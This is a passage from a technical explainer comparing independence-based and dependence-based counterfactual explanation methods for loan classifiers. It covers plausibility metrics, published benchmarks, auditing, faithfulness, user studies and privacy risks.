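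Even the strict method accounts only for the graphs on its list. Li and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes, which excludes the case where unmeasured skill affects both income and time in job. They also take the set of candidate graphs as given, but a bank would have to estimate it.

### Correlation as a middle ground

Pawelczyk and colleagues see dependence-based methods as a middle ground between assuming that features are independent and assuming a causal model that is probably wrong. Beretta describes the trade-off more generally: "as causal tools become more powerful, their domain of applicability narrows". A bank can estimate correlations using only the data it already has.

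Counterfactual methods that follow correlations can give useless advice. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, extends the salary and savings example with a safety deposit box, which only people with very high savings take out. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a classifier might learn to approve anyone who has one. But telling a refused applicant to take out a box would be absurd, since this wouldn't increase her savings. A method that follows correlations could even predict that her savings would rise if she took one out.

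The objection seems decisive for advice, but not for judging whether a record is plausible. Correlation is the right evidence that a record with a box and high savings is ordinary. Predicting that changing one feature will change another is a causal claim, and so is predicting that it won't. Independence-based methods therefore also make causal assumptions when someone uses their output as advice. They assume that changing one feature has no effect on the others, which Beckers says rarely holds.

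A lender without a trustworthy causal graph can still calculate the required change under each plausible causal direction. For income and time in job, the required changes are £10,700 and £15,000, so £15,000 is the safer advice. For income and debt, they are £15,000 and £25,000, which is a large enough gap to justify finding out more before advising anyone.

Beckers also wants explanations to include the features a person must not change. In his example, an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are enough for a loan because they lead to savings of 40,000. An applicant who is told only about the income and the deposit might spend 20,000 of those savings, and the bank would then refuse her. The refused applicant who gets a raise of £10,700 needs a similar warning, because the advice fails if she changes employer before reapplying.

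## How to test whether counterfactuals are plausible

Plausibility is easier to check than causal effects, because it concerns only which combinations of feature values occur. Data alone seldom show, for example, whether a raise would lengthen an applicant's time in the job. Researchers test plausibility by comparing counterfactuals with real records in several ways, and these tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

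### Looking at the nearest records

*yNN* is the share of a counterfactual's k nearest data points that also receive the wanted decision:

yNN(x′) = (number of the k nearest records with the wanted decision) / k

Pawelczyk and colleagues want a counterfactual to be close to people whom the classifier already approves. To test this, they use five neighbours and average the result over all valid counterfactuals.

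*Distance to the data* uses the same neighbours but ignores their decisions:

distance to the data = (1/k)·Σ d(x′, x⁽ⁱ⁾), for i = 1 to k

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th nearest record. Redelmeier and colleagues call this measure "feasibility" and also use five neighbours.

The five-person file from the FACE example is enough to show how the two measures differ. The lender refused P (0, 0), Q (0.4, 0.4) and S (0.6, 0), and approved R (0.9, 0.8) and T (1.1, 0). With k = 2 and straight-line distance, three possible counterfactuals score as follows:

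| Counterfactual | Two nearest records | yNN | Distance to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | T (approved), S (refused) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0.68, 0.63) | R (approved), Q (refused) | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| (10, −1.75) | T and R (both approved) | 1.0 | 9.26 |

The first two records have the same yNN because both lie on the approval boundary, which cuts their neighbourhoods roughly in half. A larger file would make little difference. The third record gets a perfect yNN, although it describes someone with an income of £180,000 and minus one year in the job. Redelmeier and colleagues argue that yNN measures the sensitivity of the classifier rather than the value of the counterfactual, and this example supports them.

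yNN also depends on how common the wanted decision is. If a classifier approves 93 per cent of people, a record picked at random will have a yNN of about 0.93.

Distance to the data shows that the third record is implausible, but in this file it also ranks (1, 0) above the most probable approved point, (0.68, 0.63), because S and T happen to be close to (1, 0). More data would correct this. With 1,000 past applicants, the average distance to the five nearest would be about 0.11 at (1, 0) and 0.06 at (0.68, 0.63).

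Distances to the nearest neighbours differ less between dense and sparse regions as the number of features grows. If the data spread out in every direction, the distance is proportional to the density raised to the power of −1/d, where d is the number of features. In a region with a third of the density, the neighbours are about 73 per cent farther away with two features, but only about 12 per cent farther away with ten.

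This measure also favours some methods automatically. If the file includes the applicant's own record, a counterfactual that barely differs from it has at least one close neighbour. Methods such as FACE return a training record, so their counterfactuals have one neighbour at a distance of zero.

### Density and outlier scores

A fitted model of the data can be used to score a counterfactual by its log-density, log p(x′). Under the lender's true distribution, the log-density is −2.72 at (1, 0) and −1.57 at (0.68, 0.63). The difference of 1.15 means that the density is about three times as high at the second point.

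The score is reliable only if the model fits the data well. A model that treated income and time in job as independent would give the two records densities of 0.097 and 0.104, so they would look almost equally plausible. Log-densities also shift when the units change, so they are comparable only within one data set and under one model.

Some benchmarks use the density among approved people instead of among everyone. With exact probabilities, both densities rank approved records in the same order, because the density among approved people is the overall density divided by the share approved, here 0.24. But a fitted model usually smooths the sharp drop in density at the approval boundary, so it underestimates the density of counterfactuals just inside the boundary, including those that require the smallest changes.

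In simplified form, the local outlier factor is

LOF(x′) = (average local density of the neighbours) / (local density at x′)

where local density is 1 divided by the average distance to the nearest records. If the neighbours are typically 0.05 from their own nearest records and the counterfactual is 0.15 from its nearest records, the factor is 3. This test detects isolated records but, as is probably the case with (1, 0), can pass one in a region that is sparse throughout.

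### Telling generated rows from real ones

A *discriminator* is a classifier trained on a mixture of real and generated rows to tell which are which. The score is its accuracy on new rows:

accuracy = (real rows labelled real + generated rows labelled generated) / all rows

With equal numbers of real and generated rows, an accuracy of 50 per cent means the discriminator does no better than guessing. A score slightly above that is hard to interpret. Suppose a generator makes one row in five blatantly impossible and the rest perfect. The best discriminator labels the impossible rows as generated and everything else as real. It correctly labels all the real rows and a fifth of the generated ones, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. A generator that makes every row slightly wrong could get the same score.

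The test also evaluates a whole batch, so it doesn't show whether one applicant's counterfactual is plausible. Applying it to finished counterfactuals can also mislead, because those that keep changes small cluster along the approval boundary. A discriminator could recognise them by this alone, even if every one were a real person's record.

### Why redundancy counts are unfair

*Redundancy* is the number of changed features that one can reset to their original values, one at a time, without losing the wanted decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues use it to find unnecessary changes.

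Suppose a method moves the average applicant to (1.2, 0.9), which scores 3.3. Resetting her time in job gives (1.2, 0), which still scores 2.4, so the redundancy is 1. But the reset also makes the record less typical, raising its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean from 1.45 to 4.0. Redundancy therefore penalises dependence-based methods for changing related features together, which is why Redelmeier and colleagues consider it the least important of their measures.

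Resetting features one at a time can also overstate how many changes are unnecessary. At (1.5, 2.5), the redundancy is 2 because the lender would approve the applicant after either change alone, but she still has to make one of them.

Some extra changes help keep the record probable, but others arise because the decoder rebuilds records imprecisely. One way to separate them is to count a change as redundant only if undoing it leaves the decision the same *and* doesn't make the record less probable.

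### Does a method's class predict its score?

The CARLA benchmark of 2021 was the first broad comparison of the two classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran its eleven methods on COMPAS, Give Me Some Credit and Adult, the census data on who earns more than $50,000. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with three small hidden layers. These are the yNN scores on two of the data sets:

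| Method | Class | Give Me Some Credit, neural network | Adult, neural network | Adult, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR or AR-LIME | independence-based | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CEM | independence-based | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| DiCE | independence-based | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Growing Spheres | independence-based | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wachter and colleagues | independence-based | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
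| CEM-VAE | dependence-based | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| CLUE | dependence-based | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| FACE, fixed radius | dependence-based | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| FACE, k nearest | dependence-based | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| REVISE | dependence-based | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

On Give Me Some Credit with the neural network, every dependence-based method beat every independence-based one. This is weaker evidence than it looks because 93 per cent of people in that data set have the favourable outcome. A yNN of 0.98 is therefore not far above what an arbitrary record would get. A classifier that approved everyone would match the neural network's 93 per cent accuracy.

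On the Adult dataset, where only 24 per cent of records have the favourable outcome, the two classes of method overlap in their scores. With the neural network, the dependence-based methods scored from 0.12 to 0.82 and the independence-based ones from 0.23 to 0.71. The classifier mattered as much as the class of method. When logistic regression replaced the neural network, CLUE fell from 0.82 to 0.33 and REVISE rose from 0.20 to 0.62.

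yNN is higher on average for dependence-based methods, and Pawelczyk and colleagues infer that these methods' counterfactuals are less often outliers. But yNN doesn't detect outliers. It also leaves out cases where a method finds no valid counterfactual. AR-LIME's score of 0.89 on Give Me Some Credit covers only the 7 per cent of people for whom it found one.

### When two tests reverse the ranking

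Later that year, Redelmeier and colleagues ran CARLA's methods, MCCE and their baseline on 1,000 people from each of two data sets, where CARLA's published results had used 100. They also corrected an error in CARLA's code for counting changes to immutable features, and they added distance to the data. Their results for Adult with a neural network include the following:

| Method | yNN | Distance to the data | Features changed | Redundancy | Valid |
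|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 0.69 | 0.23 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 25% |
| CEM | 0.27 | 0.18 | 4.94 | 3.94 | 100% |
| DiCE | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.56 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | 0.33 | 0.22 | 5.50 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.12 | 6.00 | 4.27 | 48% |
| C-CHVAE | 0.02 | 0.05 | 8.74 | 7.05 | 100% |
| CEM-VAE | 0.27 | 0.18 | 4.94 | 3.94 | 100% |
| CLUE | 0.86 | 0.27 | 7.43 | 7.81 | 100% |
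| CRUDS | 1.00 | 0.49 | 8.92 | 11.84 | 40% |
| FACE, k nearest | 0.62 | 0.10 | 7.09 | 4.99 | 100% |
| REVISE | 0.59 | 0.12 | 8.15 | 9.17 | 100% |
| Baseline (real records) | 0.68 | 0.13 | 3.42 | 1.94 | 100% |
| MCCE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 100% |

C-CHVAE has the best distance to the data and the worst yNN, while CRUDS has the best yNN and the worst distance. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals resemble many real people, but the classifier refuses nearly all of those people, so an applicant who followed the advice only approximately might well be refused again. CRUDS places its counterfactuals so far inside the region the classifier approves that they end up far from the data.

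The classes overlap on distance too. On Adult, the independence-based methods range from 0.12 to 0.47 and the dependence-based ones from 0.05 to 0.49. On Give Me Some Credit, the ranges barely overlap, at 0.13 to 0.42 and 0.04 to 0.14 respectively. Although MCCE models the data, its counterfactuals were farther from real records on both data sets than those of the baseline, which simply chooses a real record.

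CEM and CEM-VAE have identical averages on Adult and nearly identical ones on Give Me Some Credit. This suggests that the autoencoder penalty had almost no effect in this run, although Redelmeier and colleagues don't say so. The two methods did differ in the CARLA paper, where average redundancy on Adult with the neural network was 9.68 for CEM-VAE and 3.96 for CEM. The CARLA library's CEM-VAE evidently behaved differently in the two papers.

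In the redundancy column, the values for CLUE, CRUDS and REVISE exceed the number of features changed, which is impossible if both measures count the same changes. Perhaps the software ignores tiny differences in one count but includes them in the other. That would again penalise autoencoder methods, because their decoders seldom reproduce a value exactly.

### Impossible records from both classes

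Individual counterfactuals can be worse than the averages suggest. Redelmeier and colleagues reported every method's counterfactual for the first person in each test set, to avoid choosing a flattering case. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, three independence-based methods produced implausible values. Growing Spheres and the method of Wachter and colleagues set the use of unsecured credit lines to −35 and −61, and DiCE raised the debt ratio from 0 to 1,097.

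The dependence-based methods did no better. For a 39-year-old man in the Adult data, CRUDS returned an age of 80 and an education level of 21, on a scale that ends at 16. CLUE returned a negative capital loss, as did Growing Spheres. In the 2024 version of the paper, CRUDS again returned an education level of 21, this time for the 20-year-old whose age CLUE had changed to 11.

Limits on each feature would catch all the impossible values, but not odd combinations. For the 39-year-old, AR-LIME changed his marital status to married but left him recorded as not a husband. This combination is possible, for example if he lives in a relative's household, but unusual. C-CHVAE and CRUDS changed both features together, as one would hope of a dependence-based method.

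### Cost results are not plausibility results

For the 2024 version, Redelmeier and colleagues compared MCCE with six methods meant to stay near the data. They added a home-equity credit data set and German Credit, explained a neural network's decisions in each case, and tested 1,000 people per data set, or 200 for German Credit. The table shows some of the results for Adult and the home-equity data:

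| Method | Features changed, Adult | L1 cost, Adult | Immutable features changed, Adult | Seconds for everyone, Adult | L1 cost, home equity | Counterfactuals returned, home equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE | 7.76 | 3.13 | 0.00 | 86 | 2.08 | 1,000 |
| CEM-VAE | 6.92 | 3.18 | 1.38 | 646 | 3.11 | 478 |
| CLUE | 13.00 | 7.83 | 1.36 | 2,754 | 2.40 | 99 |
| CRUDS | 7.87 | 3.90 | 0.00 | 10,018 | 9.32 | 592 |
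| FACE | 7.03 | 3.27 | 1.40 | 4,151 | 3.01 | 1,000 |
| REVISE | 5.54 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 8,400 | 1.64 | 926 |
| MCCE | 2.70 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 15 | 1.95 | 1,000 |

MCCE changed the fewest features on all four data sets and had the lowest L1 distance on three. Only MCCE and C-CHVAE returned a valid counterfactual for everyone without changing immutable features. REVISE had a lower L1 distance than MCCE on the home-equity data, but that average covers only the 926 people for whom it found a counterfactual, and the other 74 may have needed larger changes. MCCE was the fastest on every data set, though on the home-equity data it took 15 seconds and C-CHVAE took 16.

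Those results make a good case for MCCE on size of change, coverage and speed, but they can't be used to compare plausibility, because the table has no yNN, distance to the data or density. Redelmeier and colleagues checked plausibility only for MCCE's own samples. On the home-equity data, the histograms and correlations of the generated rows closely matched those of the real rows. Across the four data sets, discriminators correctly told generated rows from real ones 56 to 63 per cent of the time.

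The conclusion that MCCE's counterfactuals are difficult to tell from real data comes from tests on the rows that MCCE samples before it picks the one with the fewest and smallest changes. That choice can favour unusual rows. In an example from the 2021 paper, MCCE's answer changed five features. Allowing a sixth change and a slightly larger distance from the original row would have given a counterfactual very close to real records.

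### Benchmarks by other groups

The survey whose search-strategy grouping Redelmeier and colleagues adopted also includes a benchmark on four data sets and two classifiers, with 100 people for each pair of data set and classifier. It measured implausibility as the distance from the counterfactual to the closest real record. CEM, the method of Wachter and colleagues and a prototype-based method did best, although the first two are independence-based. A counterfactual can often score well on this measure just by staying near an applicant in a dense region of the data. According to the survey, the measure may not detect implausible combinations of feature values. The three best-scoring methods also often returned no counterfactual.

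In this benchmark, the survey found that methods using real records or real feature values offered the best compromise, without outstanding results on any one property. Redelmeier and colleagues overstate this finding when they cite it as showing that instance-based methods perform best on every property.

These older results are mostly of historical interest now, because newer benchmarks cover more methods and check the software more carefully. *RecourseBench*, from the University of Waterloo, includes 27 methods. Its developers tried to reproduce the main claims of each method's original paper, and they point out that CARLA had no systematic check of this kind. Their "yNN" is a different measure from CARLA's. It is the average distance to the five nearest training records, so lower is better. These are some results with a neural network, none of them for a method by the benchmark's own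 team:

| Method | Class | Distance to the data, credit | Valid, credit | Distance to the data, COMPAS | Valid, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | independence-based | 0.213 | 70% | 0.011 | 74% |
| DiCE | independence-based | 0.323 | 100% | 0.022 | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | independence-based | 1.229 | 100% | 0.009 | 100% |
| FACE | dependence-based | 0.148 | 90% | 0.005 | 84% |
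| REVISE | dependence-based | 0.243 | 58% | 0.054 | 70% |
| CRUDS | dependence-based | 0.248 | 100% | 0.008 | 56% |
| C-CHVAE | dependence-based | 0.903 | 100% | 0.148 | 100% |
| CFVAE | dependence-based | 0.037 | 100% | 0.008 | 38% |

The classes overlap again. On the credit data, counterfactuals from CFVAE, another autoencoder method, were the closest to real records, but they were about twelve times as far from people's original records as those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. C-CHVAE, which came closest to the data on Adult in 2021, was one of the farthest from the credit data. On COMPAS, all three independence-based methods came closer to the data than REVISE and C-CHVAE did.

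Each setting includes at most 50 people, so a validity of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. For REVISE, FACE, CRUDS and the method of Wachter and colleagues, the developers used neither the original code nor the original data, so the results for these methods may partly reflect the new implementations.

The *CEL* benchmark of Furman and colleagues is larger, with 14 methods and 18 data sets. It averages over two types of classifier and repeats each test on five splits of the data. Its normalizing flow assigned high densities to counterfactuals from PPCEF and C-CHVAE, and lower densities to those from DiCE. This supports the expected advantage of dependence-based methods, but two members of the team also helped develop PPCEF, which optimises a flow's density directly. The team chose the benchmark's type of flow based on the PPCEF paper.

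*CEL* also names different methods as best in different places. In discussing its results, it singles out PPCEF and C-CHVAE for density, but it concludes that SACE, a method that works from past cases, stays closest to the data manifold, with larger changes as the trade-off.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) gives clearer support for building plausibility into the search. Methods that optimise for plausibility consistently produced plausible counterfactuals on both data sets tested, and the others, including that of Wachter and colleagues, did worse. The size of the gap depended on the data set, and the paper recommends tuning each method separately for every data set.

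Dependence-based methods do better on average in these benchmarks, but the differences within each class are often larger than the difference between the classes. A method's output therefore still needs to be tested, even when its class is known.

### How the set-up can pick the winner

Most comparisons come from papers that present a new method. Stefanowski (2026), who also co-authored the PPCEF paper, observes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that such papers generally show the new method winning on selected measures, that many of these measures conflict, and that there are too few comparative studies. In the 2021 results on Adult, the best method depends on the measure. C-CHVAE does best on distance to the data, CRUDS on yNN, AR-LIME on the number of changes, and CEM on L1 cost.

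Measures for evaluating other kinds of explanation can also disagree. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) cites a benchmark for feature-importance explanations in which popular measures correlated only weakly and could produce contradictory rankings.

Tuning can unintentionally bias a comparison. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose the radius for FACE because it balanced high yNN with low cost, then reported that this version had the highest yNN among dependence-based methods. It would be fairer to choose settings on one group of people and report results on another.

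Default settings can instead make rival methods look bad. In the 2024 comparison, Redelmeier and colleagues used CARLA's defaults for the other methods, except for CLUE on two data sets. Most of the autoencoders trained for only five passes through the data, and CLUE's for one. The 11-year-old may therefore result as much from an undertrained autoencoder as from a flaw in CLUE.

Results also depend on the software version. On the Adult dataset, REVISE changed an average of 1.33 immutable features in the 2021 paper and none in the 2024 paper, while CEM-VAE's validity fell from 100 to 50 per cent.

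Many of these results also rest on simplified data. Because several methods can't handle categorical features with more than two values, CARLA reduces each one to its most common value and "everything else", so country of origin becomes US or non-US. This hides many of the combinations that a plausibility test should catch. When Redelmeier and colleagues reran MCCE on Adult with the full categories, the number of changed features rose from 2.70 to 3.14 and the L1 distance from 0.56 to 0.90. The classifier was also different, but these figures suggest that the simplified task is easier.

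Methods compared in the same table may be evaluated with different models. In the PAR experiments, Sabu and colleagues used a different classifier and a different density model for PAR's binned data, so validity and plausibility did not mean quite the same thing in every row.

Counterfactuals can be compared on several measures at once by keeping every candidate that no other candidate beats on all of them. Stefanowski describes an approach that pools the counterfactuals from several methods, keeps this *Pareto front*, and picks the candidate closest to an ideal point that combines the best value on each measure. For the two-feature lender, suppose the measures are L1 cost and squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The point (0, 2) is eliminated because (1, 0) beats it on both. Of the remaining three, (1, 0) has the lowest L1 cost and (0.68, 0.63) is the most probable. If each measure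 is rescaled so that the best of the three scores 0 and the worst scores 1, the candidate closest to the ideal point is (0.8, 0.4).

### A checking procedure

Someone who wants to check a method on their own data could proceed as follows.

1. **Reject impossible records.** Check ranges, categories, immutable features and known contradictions, and report how many counterfactuals fail.
2. **Keep some real records aside.** Use records that played no part in fitting the method to build the test. Leave out the applicant's own record as well.
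3. **Score real approved people in the same way.** A distance or log-density means little until one knows what ordinary approved records score.
4. **Score shuffled records.** Take real records, shuffle each column separately and run the test on them. For the two-feature lender, their average squared Mahalanobis distance would be 5.6, compared with 2 for real applicants. If shuffled records score as well as real ones, the test can't detect broken dependence.
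5. **Combine tests that fail in different ways.** Use distance or density to find unusual records and yNN to find precarious approvals, and compare yNN with the overall approval rate. If the method optimises a density, use a different kind of model to judge it.
6. **Compare methods on the same people.** Restrict the averages to people for whom every method found a valid counterfactual, and report the failures separately.
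7. **Read some of the records.** Convert them back to pounds, years and job titles, and include the worst-scoring ones along with a random selection.

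## Choosing a class of method for a given purpose

The best class of method depends mainly on what the explanation is for. An implausible counterfactual is a defect if someone will act on it, but an auditor may be looking for one.

### Auditing a classifier

Suppose the two-feature lender's software enters 0 years when an applicant's job history is missing, and most of these applicants happened to repay their loans. A classifier trained on these records might learn to approve anyone with less than a year in the job, as well as everyone who passes the usual rule. A refused applicant earns £22,500 and has been in her job for two years, which puts her at (−0.5, −1). Under the usual rule, she would need a raise of £30,000. The closest counterfactual by L1 distance keeps her income the same and cuts her time in the job to just under a year.

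This would be terrible advice, but it shows an auditor that the classifier has a serious fault. A method that requires typical records can hide the fault by giving an answer that looks sensible. With the median density as the threshold, as in the PPCEF example, the counterfactual would be an income of £43,200 after almost seven years in the job, because no record with less than a year in the job reaches that density.

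An auditor also needs a method that searches in every direction. Gradient descent from this applicant's record would probably raise both features, because that increases the score, and never reach the short job histories. Growing Spheres would find them quickly, and an exact method for tree ensembles would be certain to find them. Returning the nearest approved customer might also reveal the fault, because the file includes people with missing histories.

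### Does a plausible answer describe the classifier?

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, raise a more general objection to methods such as REVISE, which use a separate model of the data to keep counterfactuals realistic. The resulting counterfactual depends partly on that model, so it may look plausible without showing what the classifier has learned.

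In one experiment, three methods altered an image of a handwritten nine so that a network trained to recognise digits would classify it as a seven. The network classified all three results as sevens with high confidence, yet they looked very different. The result from the method of Wachter and colleagues was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, while REVISE produced something much more like a seven. We therefore can't use validity to decide which image best represents what the network has learned about sevens.

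Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual *faithful* if it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about the data. They measure this using the classifier's raw score for a class, treating records with higher scores as more typical of that class. The *energy* of a record is minus its score, so low-energy records count as probable. Starting from random records, they take repeated noisy steps towards lower energy to produce a sample of records that the classifier associates with the wanted decision. Unfaithfulness is the counterfactual's average distance to this sample, and implausibility is its average distance to real records of the wanted class.

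Their method, ECCCo, searches for a record that gets the wanted decision while penalising distance from the factual, high energy and uncertainty about the class. It uses no separate model of the data. These are some results on California housing data, where lower is better in both columns:

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
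| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |

With ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were about 7 per cent less unfaithful than REVISE's but more than three times as implausible. Altmeyer and colleagues accept this because they think a counterfactual should look implausible if the classifier has learned implausible patterns. With networks that had also learned to generate data, the two methods did about equally well. REVISE was at least as faithful as Wachter and colleagues' plain search with both kinds of network, so these results are not evidence that fitting a model of the data makes counterfactuals less faithful.

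The measure of faithfulness also has a weakness, which the two-feature lender makes easy to see. If the raw score for approval is 2·x1 + x2 − 2, the implied density is proportional to

e^(2·x1 + x2 − 2)

This keeps growing as income and time in job increase. If we limit both features to three standard deviations, the most "typical" approved applicant earns £75,000 after 18 years in the job. A linear classifier has learned which direction leads to approval, but not where applicants are. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless we restrain the energy term, which may be the same problem.

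The objection seems strong for audits and weaker for advice. If the classifier approves an altered record, that record would have got the loan, whichever method found it. An applicant needs a true and useful statement like this, and has little use for a representative picture of everything the classifier has learned. An auditor does need that picture, or at least its oddest parts. A lender can serve both purposes by computing both the closest counterfactual and a plausible one. If the plausible one requires much larger changes to the record, that is a reason to examine the classifier.

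### Changing the classifier instead

If the faithful counterfactual is implausible, one can also try to improve the classifier. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning. The method compares each one with a real record of the desired class, then adjusts the classifier to lower the real record's energy and raise the counterfactual's. Changes that make a record less like those of real applicants gradually stop leading to approval. The method also takes unfinished counterfactuals, which differ only slightly from the original records, and trains the classifier to keep the original decision for them.

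On three of four real tabular data sets, this training reduced the average distance from counterfactuals to real records of the wanted class by 10 or 11 per cent. On the fourth, Adult, the change was close to zero. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to Adult's many categorical features, which make it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training. A second measure, which compares the distribution of the counterfactuals with that of the real records, improved by 25 to 63 per cent on all four data sets.

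The share of searches that found a valid counterfactual fell from 99 to 68 per cent on Adult and from 100 to 72 per cent on credit card data, although longer searches might find some of the missing counterfactuals. Accuracy stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

The training can also make a classifier rely less on an immutable feature by leaving that feature out of the comparison with real records. When Altmeyer and colleagues protected age, the average distance to a valid counterfactual fell by 66 per cent on Give Me Some Credit and 44 per cent on the housing data, but rose by 18 per cent on the credit card data. A lender would therefore have to test the effect on its own records. The method needs a differentiable classifier and an owner willing to retrain it, so outside auditors and most users of tree ensembles cannot use it.

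### What user studies show

A counterfactual can do well on every computed measure and still not help anyone. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, cite a 2021 survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods, in which only 21 per cent included user evaluations and only 7 per cent used them to compare methods. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) put the number of methods at more than 120 but relied on the 2021 survey for the share tested on users. There doesn't seem to be a newer figure for that share. For explainable AI in general, Stefanowski cites a review of 381 papers, of which only 5 per cent focused on evaluation in any depth.

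*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) is the most direct test of plausible against closest counterfactuals. Participants played a game in which they looked after a pack of aliens and had to try to work out which of five plants to feed them. The pack grew after good choices and shrank after bad ones. After every second round, players saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, while the other saw counterfactuals taken from the training data. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and kept 74 after removing those who had answered carelessly or too fast.

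The group given the closest counterfactuals ended up with more aliens than the group given plausible ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. The difference was significant only in the last two of the 12 rounds, at 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was not significant when averaged over the whole game. The groups rated their explanations about equally useful, and the group given the closest counterfactuals did no better when asked which plants mattered.

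The result supports using closest counterfactuals to help someone learn how an unfamiliar system responds, but it is weak evidence about which counterfactuals to use for advice. The players knew nothing about alien diets, so a typical meal could not have looked more sensible to them than an unusual one. Kuhl and colleagues drew the training data from a set that contained every combination of plants equally often, so the features were more or less unrelated. Restricting counterfactuals to training records therefore made the proposed changes larger without conveying anything about how the features depend on each other.

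In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot study of loan advice in which 20 people each chose between two counterfactuals in 20 scenarios. They picked the one closer to the original application 64 per cent of the time and the one with fewer changes 69 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their reasons varied. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, while two others would change the loan amount first.

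In a second study, with about 40 people over two days, Choudhury and colleagues estimated how hard each person found each change. A model combining these personal weights with limits on how large a change the person would accept predicted 84 per cent of choices. This is a good reason to offer applicants several options or to ask them what they can change. It doesn't help much in choosing between independence-based and dependence-based methods, because Choudhury and colleagues generated each feature of their loan applications independently.

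Domnich and colleagues collected a larger set of ratings that is more relevant to that question. They wrote 30 scenarios and had 206 people rate each for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, then excluded 10 of the raters. Some scenarios changed connected features, such as hours of study and average grade, in contradictory directions. These contradictions were meant to lower the rating for consistency, which measured whether the parts of an explanation fit together.

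Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, used the ratings to predict satisfaction on a six-point scale. An extra point for feasibility, or for belief that the changes would work, went with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. An extra point for consistency went with only 0.07 more when the other ratings stayed the same, but this rose to 0.32 when feasibility and belief were left out of the calculation. Contradictory changes may therefore lower satisfaction mostly by making advice look impractical or unlikely to work. However, the same people gave all the ratings, so a general liking for a scenario could have raised every score.

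Computed measures are poor predictors of how people rate counterfactuals. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, distance to the data, number of changes and size of change had almost no correlation with the combined rating. Only the *trust score* correlated with it, at 0.31. This score measures how much closer a counterfactual is to records of its new class than to those of any other class.

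The pattern also differed between data sets. The researchers found that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but seemed to prefer more comprehensive changes for obesity. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, because 1 was the best rating and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. All the counterfactuals came from one prototype-based method, so the study can't rank classes of method either.

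High ratings don't guarantee that an explanation is useful. *ACTER* (2024) tested counterfactuals for systems that learn by trial and error. Users rated them better than other explanations on every quality, but were no better at finding and correcting the system's failures with them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) recommends involving users only after a method has been shown to be connected to the network's real decision process, because explanations can otherwise create too much trust.

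None of these studies followed applicants who acted on the advice or compared independence-based with dependence-based methods on data with known correlations. The case for using dependence-based methods to give advice therefore depends mostly on the argument about unrealistic combinations.

### Whose data the answer reveals

A method that returns a training record shows the applicant another customer's record, and removing the name may not protect that customer. Suppose a bank's 10,000 customers are spread evenly over 50 ages, two sexes, five family sizes and ten occupations. Each combination then describes only two people, so a neighbour or colleague could often recognise one of them and learn their income, debts and loan decision. FACE exposes more people if the bank also shows the path, because every step on it is another customer's record. NICE copies only some of a customer's values,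 but one unusual value may identify them.

Drawing new records from a fitted model reduces this risk but does not remove it. At most 1.1 per cent of MCCE's counterfactuals copied a training record, but that could still mean 11 copies in 1,000 answers, and near copies could add to that number. MCCE also takes each value from a real customer, so if only one customer earns £412,000, that income could appear in someone else's counterfactual. An autoencoder can also memorise unusual records.

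A bank can round incomes and merge rare categories before fitting the model, then discard any sample too close to a real record. These precautions help but give no formal guarantee. *Differential privacy* gives one by adding noise during fitting, which limits how much any customer's record can affect the result. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups.

Methods that use no customer records can instead reveal the classifier. The closest counterfactual normally lies on the approval boundary, and two different counterfactuals on it are enough to draw the two-feature lender's boundary. A complex classifier would take many more counterfactuals to reconstruct, but a bank that wants to keep its classifier secret should still limit how many one person can request.

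### Practical limits

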